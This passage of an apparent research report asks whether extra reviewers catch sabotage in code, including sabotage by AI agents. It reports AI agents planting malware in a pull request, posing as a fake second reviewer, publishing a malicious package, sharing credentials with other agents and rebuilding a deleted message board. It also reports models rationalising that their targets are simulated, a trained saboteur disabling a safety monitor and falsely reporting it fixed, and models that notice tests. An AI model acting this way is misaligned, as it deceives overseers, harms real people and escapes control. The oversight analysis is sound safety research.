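These were mostly tests of question answering, on models much weaker than today's. In review, the danger is that two models both overlook a flaw, which is not quite the same as agreeing on a wrong answer. The experiment by Ron and colleagues is closer to this because it measured how often AI-written programs failed on the same input. They did so far more often than they would if their failures were independent. But the AI systems in that experiment were writing code, and a model may be better at spotting a mistake in someone else's program than at avoiding it in its own.

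A shared tool can improve every reviewer and still make the group worse. Suppose an unaided reviewer has a 20% chance of finding each flaw, and an AI tool finds 60% of flaws. Reviewers who use the tool come to rely on it, so they have only a 5% chance of finding each flaw it misses. One reviewer with the tool catches 62% of flaws, about three times as many as one without it. But ten reviewers with the same tool catch 76%, while ten working independently without it catch 89%. If one of the ten uses the tool and the other nine work unaided, they catch about 95%.

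The example favors the unaided readers because it assumes that all flaws are equally hard for them to find and that their misses are independent. If people share blind spots of their own, a good tool could help the group much more.

### Blind spots with and without an assistant

Developers share blind spots, and not all of these come from AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java programming tasks. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without it. The researchers told the developers that the code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked.

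Copilot made it much easier to get the code working. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. But nobody in either group produced a fully secure solution to either task.

In the connection task, all 44 developers left out a check that the server's certificate belongs to the intended server. Without this check, an attacker may be able to impersonate that server. None of the Gmail programs the researchers analysed included any of three other recommended protections. Most developers were still confident in their work. Only four of the 44 said their connection code was insecure, and only seven said so about their Gmail code.

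A result of 0 out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. If each reviewer had a 7% chance of noticing the missing certificate check, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one of ten reviewers would notice it. This is only a rough guide, since a person may forget a safeguard while writing code and still notice its absence while reviewing. But the developers' confidence suggests most of them did not know the safeguard was missing, and a reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would be unlikely to notice.

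Asking Copilot to review the finished code helped with some flaws. When the researchers also asked it to improve the code according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing certificate checks. It did not mention the three protections missing from the Gmail programs. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do considerably better. The more lasting result is that only two developers deliberately raised security with the assistant, even though they knew the researchers would judge them on it.

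In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them work with an AI assistant. The engineers had just discussed security in the interviews, but at most two mentioned it in their first instruction to the assistant (the paper gives both none and two). Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the AI's code let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a possible attack he hadn't considered.

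Years of experience didn't predict who caught a problem, although 14 people are too few to rule out a difference. The stakes were also low, and one engineer said he would not have accepted the same code at work.

Bappy and colleagues concluded that AI assistants lead engineers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. If so, a project may lose a check without anyone noticing. An engineer who writes code by hand thinks about security at least occasionally, and the reviewer then checks it again. If the engineer leaves security to the review, only the reviewer's check remains. One participant said that he had become lazy with AI tools and that "security considerations take a backseat in my head".

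### More changes, same number of hours

Workload makes all of these problems worse. In 2026, six experts writing for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, warned that AI tools produce code quickly but maintainers still have to judge it themselves (summarised in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). They acknowledge that submissions may improve as models do, but someone has to assess the extra volume either way. Figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself, but the surge in reports to the Linux kernel's security list gives some idea of the scale.

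Suppose a maintainer spends half an hour on each change and has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw in that time. If the number of changes triples but the maintainer's hours stay the same, each change gets ten minutes. If each minute of reading has the same chance of revealing a flaw that hasn't yet been found, the chance of finding it falls to about 21%.

The extra changes also make sabotage a smaller share of the total, unless sabotage attempts increase just as fast. One sabotaged change in 10,000 becomes one in 30,000, so reviewers have even less reason to suspect an odd line. Busy reviewers are also more likely to trust a colleague's approval, as the nurses did, or to let an AI tool do the reading.

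Requiring a second approval doesn't solve this if the same people have to provide it. In the example, two reviewers who spend 15 minutes each have the same combined 50% chance as one who spends half an hour. They may do better if they notice different things, but each has to spend time understanding the change. The gain comes mainly from more hours of attention. If a project's changes triple, it can go back to half an hour per change by also tripling its number of equally good maintainers.

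### What more reviewers can repair

More reviewers should help with lapses of attention, since different people's minds tend to wander at different times. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If the same is true of code review, a second reader could catch many of the threats the first one misses.

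However, experiments with pairs of searchers have been discouraging. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which two people searched the same images. The pair missed as many rare targets as its better member did, because when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. If each had missed 30% of the targets independently, the pair would have missed only 9%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the two searchers as working together, so each may have relied on the other. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms.

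The two results may apply to different kinds of target. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that misses were almost random when targets were clearly visible, but that people more consistently missed the same targets when they were hard to see. Extra readers can therefore catch an obvious flaw that one reader missed through momentary inattention. They are less useful for ambiguous flaws, because everyone requires stronger evidence when threats are rare, and they may all dismiss the same weak evidence.

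The mammography study suggests that changing what reviewers expect can recover some of these misses. The six laboratory readers expected to see cancers. Of the 15 that radiologists had missed in the clinic, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. A project can't honestly tell its reviewers that half of all changes are sabotaged, but it can use seeded tests to make problems more common. It would have to accept more false alarms and set aside enough time to investigate them.

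Adding reviewers can worsen diffusion of responsibility, especially when they join a group in which no one in particular is assigned to read a change. It can also increase insider risk if each new reviewer can approve changes alone. If the new reviewers all use the AI tool the project already has, they will mostly repeat its findings and create more reports to sort. A third reviewer who sees two earlier approvals and uses the same assistant as both colleagues may hardly change the chance of catching a planted flaw, but the third approval will make everyone else more confident that the code is safe.

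## How have human reviewers fared against sabotage by AI systems?

In July 2026, an AI system tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and the human maintainer rejected it. This is the clearest published case of a person reviewing an AI system's deliberate attack. The other evidence comes from a malicious package that nobody had to approve, searches through old test records, and experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave.

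### The myNetwork pull request

The attempt happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. Each model worked as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps without a person directing it.

AISI ran the test 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

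AISI tested the agents under unusually permissive conditions. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs with the correct instructions.

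In the most serious run, Mythos 5 treated a real network-scanning tool called myNetwork as part of the exercise. It opened a pull request containing code to install malware and used fake identities to press for approval.

The first person known to have objected was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. According to CybersecAsia, he noticed the pull request while looking through GitHub projects to improve his programming portfolio, and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent denied this, altered the code and kept asking the maintainer to merge it. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned for this comment to read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

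This nearly worked on Demir. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he didn't know he was arguing with an AI system and began to doubt himself when both accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of his computer), used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

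AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code. But Demir had already given a public warning, so it is impossible to know whether the maintainer would have caught it alone.

The case is good evidence for the many-eyes hypothesis, and in one respect better evidence than XZ. Freund noticed a symptom of the XZ backdoor after its release, whereas Demir recognised malicious code in a proposed change, before any user had received it. He could do this only because the project was public. But nobody had assigned him to look, and a less visible project might not have had a visitor like him that week.

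The case also shows why a project shouldn't settle such disputes by vote. Two accounts vouched for the change and one person objected, so a majority would have wrongly accepted it. Demir prevailed because he could test his claim by running the code, and fake reviewers can't change the result of that test.

Testing the code was also risky. According to the passages of AISI's technical report that Willison quotes, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of the person who tried out its code. If that person had used an ordinary computer instead, the test could have exposed them to a real attack.

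### How the institute found out

AISI learned about the attack from its general security monitoring, not from anyone on GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days, since 25 July.

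Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, and AISI had no monitoring designed to do so. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the year's AI testing incidents had this lack of monitoring in common. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

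The maintainer's refusal is only weak evidence of how often maintainers accept such changes. Even if they accepted 95% of them, the only known attempt would have had a one in 20 chance of being refused. The attempt was also fairly easy to refuse, because it came from a stranger with no record of good work, and the code contained malware rather than something that could pass for an honest mistake.

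myNetwork had never trusted the agent, so the agent wasn't a hidden adversary to that project. It was closer to one inside AISI, which had given it tools, computers and an internet connection to do a job. The outsiders who saw the agent's code stopped it. People did worse at AISI, which was responsible for the agent but knew nothing until an automated alert went off.

The number of runs affected is also a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned actions, because the runs weren't independent. It took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

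### The package that nobody had to approve

Mythos 5 had more success in a different test, which had no reviewer. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package registry.

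The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

No person had to approve the package before it became public. PyPI's automated security systems removed it quickly, but only after it had affected those 15 systems.

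Human approval probably made the difference between the two cases, though the comparison is loose because the model chose different targets and methods. The maintainer of myNetwork had time to hear Demir's warning, watch the argument and decide, because the code could not reach the project's users until someone merged it. Even a very alert reader would have had to notice the package, report it and get it removed within minutes.

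### Finding the incidents afterwards

Anthropic discovered the PyPI case only because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, including the PyPI one, the earliest of which dated from April. Together they involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything.

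The search missed a fourth incident, from January. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked the set of runs containing this incident, which had also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

| Incident | Could a person refuse it beforehand? | What exposed it | Time until then |
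|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request to myNetwork | Yes | A student's reading, then a traffic alert at AISI | Up to three days for AISI |
| Package on PyPI | No | PyPI's automated checks, then Anthropic's search of old runs | About an hour for PyPI |
| January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | A chance discovery after the first search | About seven months |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own past records, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

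People can't review this many records by themselves. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged records would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Humans will see only what an automated system selects, so adding human reviewers at the end won't catch anything the system missed. This is why the first search didn't find the January incident.

### When the author's reasoning misleads the reviewer

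Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so reviewers of an AI system's work often have a record of its thinking that reviewers of human work don't have. This often makes sabotage easier to detect, but the PyPI case shows how it can fail.

Mythos 5 noted early in the run that publishing the package would be an unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incident as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. In September, after a longer investigation, the company withdrew that judgement. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what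 the model wrote.

In one of the experiments behind this change of mind, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during the run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They had the same abilities and blind spots as the original, but they hadn't read its argument for why everything was fake and had no task to finish.

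That argument also misled some automated reviewers. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably, but a new set that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A human reviewer who starts from the same explanation could easily make the same mistake, and Anthropic's staff arguably did in July.

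AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether asking the model directly would be any better. The researchers took the agent's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious pull request, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue its task, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

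With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models.

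In the XZ case, Jia Tan gave a false explanation to testers who asked about the errors they saw. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when questioned, but its answers did not predict what it would do next. A reviewer who asks a model whether its change is safe may therefore get an honest answer that reveals little about the change.

Reading the agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent would not have been enough either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, a reviewer would have seen the agent working through a technical problem.

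### An audit of five models

Another way to catch a saboteur is to examine the model instead of its code. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would reveal a model that was trying to harm the company.

Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or making damaging changes to code. Two other versions had no such training. The researchers then ran a blind auditing game, a type of test they credit to Marks and colleagues (2025), in which the auditor doesn't know which models are the saboteurs. An automated auditor put the models through about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a written report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who reviews such results in Anthropic's real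 audits, had two hours to study them.

Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to harm the company at more than 97%, and at less than 50% for each of the other two models. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, but the evidence is stronger than those odds suggest because he also found specific examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

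The automated auditor did much worse without him. Its overall report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the evidence against the other two was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and a set of averages.

For example, suppose a model produces 2,000 transcripts, and the auditor scores each from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clear sabotage). If 20 transcripts score 10 and the others average 3, the overall average is 3.07. An honest but slightly erratic model could easily average higher. But anyone who sorts the transcripts by score and reads the top 20 will see only sabotage.

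Bowman could not have read every transcript, because two hours would have allowed less than four seconds for each, so he went through those with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The automated auditor was good at finding suspicious transcripts, and Bowman recognised that a few of them mattered more than all the others. Averaging fails much as a majority vote does, because it lets many unremarkable observations outweigh a few decisive ones.

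The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because all five models were more erratic than the ones Anthropic releases, which made the averages less useful. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would have been easy to spot from their scores if the two honest models had behaved as well as a normal release.

In a more important respect, the audit was far easier, because the saboteurs did not hide. Nobody had trained them to evade the audit or to behave well when they suspected a test. Two of them did things that a capable adversary would not. One, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's detection and reported that the problem was fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

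Bowman also knew he was looking for saboteurs, and three of the five models were saboteurs. Saboteurs would presumably be very rare in an ordinary audit, and the research on rare targets suggests that auditors would then want more evidence before raising the alarm. They would probably still catch models as blatant as these, but they could miss one whose worst transcript was only slightly odd. One of the honest models gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. An auditor who has seen honest models do this may be inclined to dismiss the same behavior in a dishonest one.

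The sample is also only three cases. As with the three Minnesota patches, catching all three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%. With only one auditor, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from the auditor's skill. Bowman was unusually well qualified, and a second or third auditor with less experience might have added little.

People have done less well when the sabotage was harder to recognise. In an April 2026 study of sabotaged research code, people with AI assistance scored 0.68 at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first fix they proposed was right 38% of the time.

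Later events were less encouraging than the January audit. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had not warned it of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. The model misbehaved in a kind of situation the company had never tested, a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. If none of the 700 scenarios in an audit triggers a behaviour, the transcripts will contain no evidence of it, and adding reviewers will not help.

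### Many attempts, many copies

Some of what Mythos 5 did resembled the XZ attack, in which extra accounts also put pressure on a maintainer, but it required less time and effort. Jia Tan's XZ campaign took more than two years, whereas the timeline of the myNetwork attack covers 34.5 hours. The agent's haste made it easier to catch, because it had no reputation to draw on. But an operator can run many agents at once and still succeed if some of them fail.

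Suppose that an AI system submits a malicious change to 100 projects, and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing it. On average, ten will accept, and the chance that all 100 refuse is less than one in 30,000. Review looks excellent to any single project, yet the adversary almost certainly succeeds somewhere. However, dozens of maintainers will also have rejected the attack. If one of them raises the alarm and the projects that accepted the change hear about it in time, they can remove it. Most projects refuse quietly, so their refusals don't warn the others.

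Copies can also help one another. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI researchers said their agents had used an internal software store as a message board for weeks, sharing credentials and dividing up work. After the company deleted the message board, the agents rebuilt it by another method. But Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of its four incidents.

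Cooperation between copies of a model also weakens a rule that requires two approvals. Mythos 5 had to invent a second reviewer for myNetwork, but when one copy reviews another's code, there is already a second reviewer with a legitimate account.

Defenders have some advantages against AI adversaries that they lack against people. Whoever was behind Jia Tan remains free to try again under another name, but when AISI discovered the July attack, it could suspend Mythos 5 and three other powerful models across the institute. Researchers can also rerun a model in the same situation dozens of times, changing one detail at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. This can show how the model tends to behave, whereas a human suspect's record may consist of one ambiguous patch.

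The advantage shrinks if models can tell they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5, the one model in the comparison that never attacked, more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it. It may be better behaved than the others or just better at noticing tests, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

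Experts disagree about how far to generalise from the July attack. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of whom have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Later tests give his concern some support. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Mitchell's point still applies, though, because in these tests too the model was asked to complete a hacking exercise with its safeguards off.

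None of these incidents involved the adversary that would be hardest for reviewers to catch, an AI system that does good work for months and then slips one subtle flaw into code its own organisation asked it to write. No such case has been published, but it is unclear how reassuring that is. Anthropic's search of 481 million records is by far the largest anyone has described, but it began by looking for signs that a model had reached the internet, so that first filter could have missed a flaw that a model planted in ordinary code without leaving its assigned workspace.

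## What makes an additional reviewer of an AI system worth having?

An extra reviewer is useful if they can see the sabotage, have a fair chance of recognising something the others missed, and can get somebody to act on it. The two main ways for organisations to add reviewers are to rely on a crowd of outsiders who report whatever they notice, or to assign a fixed number of people to check the same AI work (redundant monitoring).

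### A crowd or a fixed team?

| | Crowd of outsiders | Assigned reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Public code, released products, and anything an AI system does to outside computers | Whatever the organisation gives them, such as code changes and transcripts |
| What they get or owe | Usually nothing, sometimes a reward for a valid report | A salary or fee, and a duty to check each item |
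| Sabotage they are likely to miss | Damage to internal code, research or training | Damage in records that nobody selected for them, and flaws they all find hard to recognise |

A crowd of reviewers does well on things that many people look at. Suppose 10,000 people follow a public project, one in 1,000 of them opens a given change, and each person who opens it has an independent 30% chance of recognising sabotage. The crowd then has about a 95% chance of catching it, compared with 66% for three assigned reviewers of the same skill. If only 100 people follow the project, the crowd's chance falls to 3% and the assigned reviewers' stays at 66%, so an adversary that can choose its target will prefer a project with fewer followers.

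Outsiders rarely see a laboratory's internal code or transcripts, so they can't catch problems there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Even outsiders whose own systems are affected may not notice. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after its incidents had not noticed them.

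Assigned reviewers can see more, but having them all check the same work leaves less time for other work. Suppose one of 1,000 transcripts contains sabotage, and reviewers have time for 300 readings, each with an independent 30% chance of catching it. If they read 300 different transcripts once, they have a 9% chance of finding the sabotage. If they read 100 transcripts three times each, the chance is only 6.6%, and it would be lower if the three readers tended to miss the same things. When a team can't read everything, a second reading therefore makes sense only for items that are especially suspicious or dangerous.

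### Rewards for reporting AI flaws

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a way to make better use of outsiders in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They observed that people who find a software vulnerability have established ways to report it, whereas people who find a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell and may risk losing their account or being sued. They recommended three changes:

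- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- AI companies should run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and should promise not to take legal action against people who search in good faith.
- A central body should pass reports on to every company that might be affected, because a flaw in one model often works on others.

The third recommendation addresses a weakness in the myNetwork case, where one project's refusal would not have warned any others. But the proposal mainly covers flaws that a user can find. An outsider can report that a released model inserts a vulnerability when asked for ordinary code, but not that the same model damaged an experiment inside the laboratory.

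Bounties for AI flaws have mostly concerned misuse. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets a model to answer dangerous questions it should refuse. The adversary in such a case is a person attacking the model. Neither offer covered evidence that a model had secretly worked against its developer, and no major bounty appears to reward that specifically.

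A bounty for sabotage would be hard to run. A searcher can prove a jailbreak by repeating it, but a single act of sabotage may depend on circumstances inside the company that nobody outside can recreate. The searcher would also have to show that the flaw was deliberate, which even kernel developers with the full history of a patch find difficult. A bounty also yields less as the easy finds run out, and subtle sabotage is unlikely to be among them.

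California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering sabotage. It defines critical safety incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such incidents to the state, and members of the public can report them too. The law offers no reward, but it protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. This protection may matter more than a bounty, since employees are the most likely to have seen the evidence.

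### Responsibility, expertise and identity

Naming the person responsible for a review takes little effort and should reduce diffusion of responsibility. But the trial at Meta measured only speed, and nobody seems to have tested whether named reviewers find more flaws. Work also stops when the named person is away, and a reviewer who expects to be blamed for missing a flaw may flag too much.

The evidence is better for adding people with different methods or expertise. Pairing a code reader with a tester reduced misses in the railway signalling data, and both security engineers who looked at Braz and colleagues' code found both vulnerabilities. Such people are expensive and scarce, and only someone equally knowledgeable can check what they report. The evidence also concerns accidental flaws or deliberately inserted textbook ones, so it doesn't show which mix of skills works best against an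 AI system that is trying to avoid notice.

Verifying identity prevents one adversary from posing as several reviewers. This probably happened with XZ Utils and certainly happened with myNetwork. Debian's existing developers already confirm the identity of anyone who wants to join them. Suppose 1% of the people who can approve changes are hidden adversaries. If a project picks two at random, the chance that both are adversaries is about one in 10,000. If an adversary can also supply the second account, the chance rises to one in 100, so the second approval adds no protection.

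Identity checks exclude honest contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a government could give its agent real documents that pass them. They also don't show that reviewers are independent, because two verified colleagues may share an employer, a blind spot or an AI assistant. For AI reviewers, the project would need to know which model is behind each account, because two approvals from copies of one model are worth little more than one. There are no good figures on how much sabotage identity checks prevent.

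### Rebuilding the program

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical program, byte for byte. Independent people can then rebuild a published program and compare it with the official copy. If the two differ, something other than the published source went into one of them.

This kind of reviewer doesn't need to understand the code or recognise a clever flaw, so the check works as well on subtle tampering as on crude tampering. One honest person with a clean machine is enough to show a mismatch. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers altered one of the software company SolarWinds' products during the build but left the source code that its developers read unchanged. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered product. Comparing it with an independent rebuild should have exposed the difference.

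The check is useless if the sabotage is in the source, because the rebuilt copy will contain it too. In XZ Utils, part of the backdoor was in the release archive that distributions used but not in the project's public repository, so rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra material, but release archives often contain automatically generated files, so a difference alone would not have looked alarming.

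The main difficulty is the engineering needed to remove harmless differences, such as the time of the build. In a 2025 study of nixpkgs, a very large collection of open-source packages, Julien Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann found that the share they could rebuild identically rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023. That still leaves about one package in eleven with a mismatch. These mismatches are nearly always innocent, and an adversary could hide among them.

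A laboratory could use reproducible builds for much of its own software. It can't cheaply do the same for a large model, because it would have to repeat the training, and small numerical differences between runs would probably produce a different model anyway. The method could show that a program matches the code a model wrote, but not that either the code or the model is safe.

### Seeded tests

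Airports run seeded tests on their baggage screeners using threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm learns that the threat was artificial, and one who lets the bag through learns that they missed it. The pictures make threats less rare for the screener, which should counter some of the low-prevalence effect. Managers can also use the pictures to measure a catch rate, which they could never do with real bombs.

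Such a rate measures only the part of the process that the test exercises. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners had worked with projected images for years. In one attempt a metal detector went off, and the officer who then searched the investigator by hand missed a fake bomb taped to his back. A manager who looked only at scores on projected images would not have learned about problems with hand searches.

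Software engineers have a related method that also estimates how many flaws remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. If overseers insert S faults, and reviewers find s of those and n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

n × S / s

Suppose a program is seeded with 20 faults, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the reviewers have found about three quarters of the real faults, so the estimated total is 40 and ten are left. Now suppose the program also contains five flaws planted by an adversary, and reviewers have only a 10% chance of finding each. They will probably find one at most, which barely changes the estimate, so the figures will give no sign of the four or five that remain.

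Seeded tests are therefore much better at revealing poor reviewers than at proving that good ones would stop a hidden adversary. A project clearly has a problem if its reviewers miss most seeded faults, but catching nearly all of them shows only that the reviewers can find the kinds of fault its overseers thought of.

Estimating how often a reviewer catches planted faults takes a fair number of tests. A reviewer who handles 2,000 changes a year, with one test for every 50 real changes, will see 40 tests. If they catch 30, their true catch rate for faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. That range is too wide to rank individual reviewers, though a project could get a more precise figure for its whole team. The tests add only 2% to the workload, but someone has to write convincing ones and make sure none reaches users. Reviewers may also come to assume that anything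 suspicious is a test.

The mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues shows that overseers can insert test cases into real professional work without disrupting it. No AI laboratory seems to have published a comparable catch rate for the people who review its models' code. That rate is probably the most useful missing number, since without it nobody can tell whether a laboratory's next reviewer would raise the catch rate by 20 percentage points or by one.

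### External auditors by 31 December

In 2023 seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The current plan is a little more definite. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page White House accord with four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members who oversee all of this.

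In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments sets a minimum for what an auditor must be able to see.

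Under the accord, the auditor's job is to review the controls, so it mainly checks the other reviewers rather than each piece of work. That could be valuable, since AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its agents during the July test and a competent auditor would probably have asked about it. But the White House statement concentrates on models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which fits the incidents of summer 2026 better than it fits a model that plants a subtle flaw in code it has permission to write.

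Independence is a more basic concern, because each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of such arrangements in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers took away the choice of auditor, paid the auditors from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

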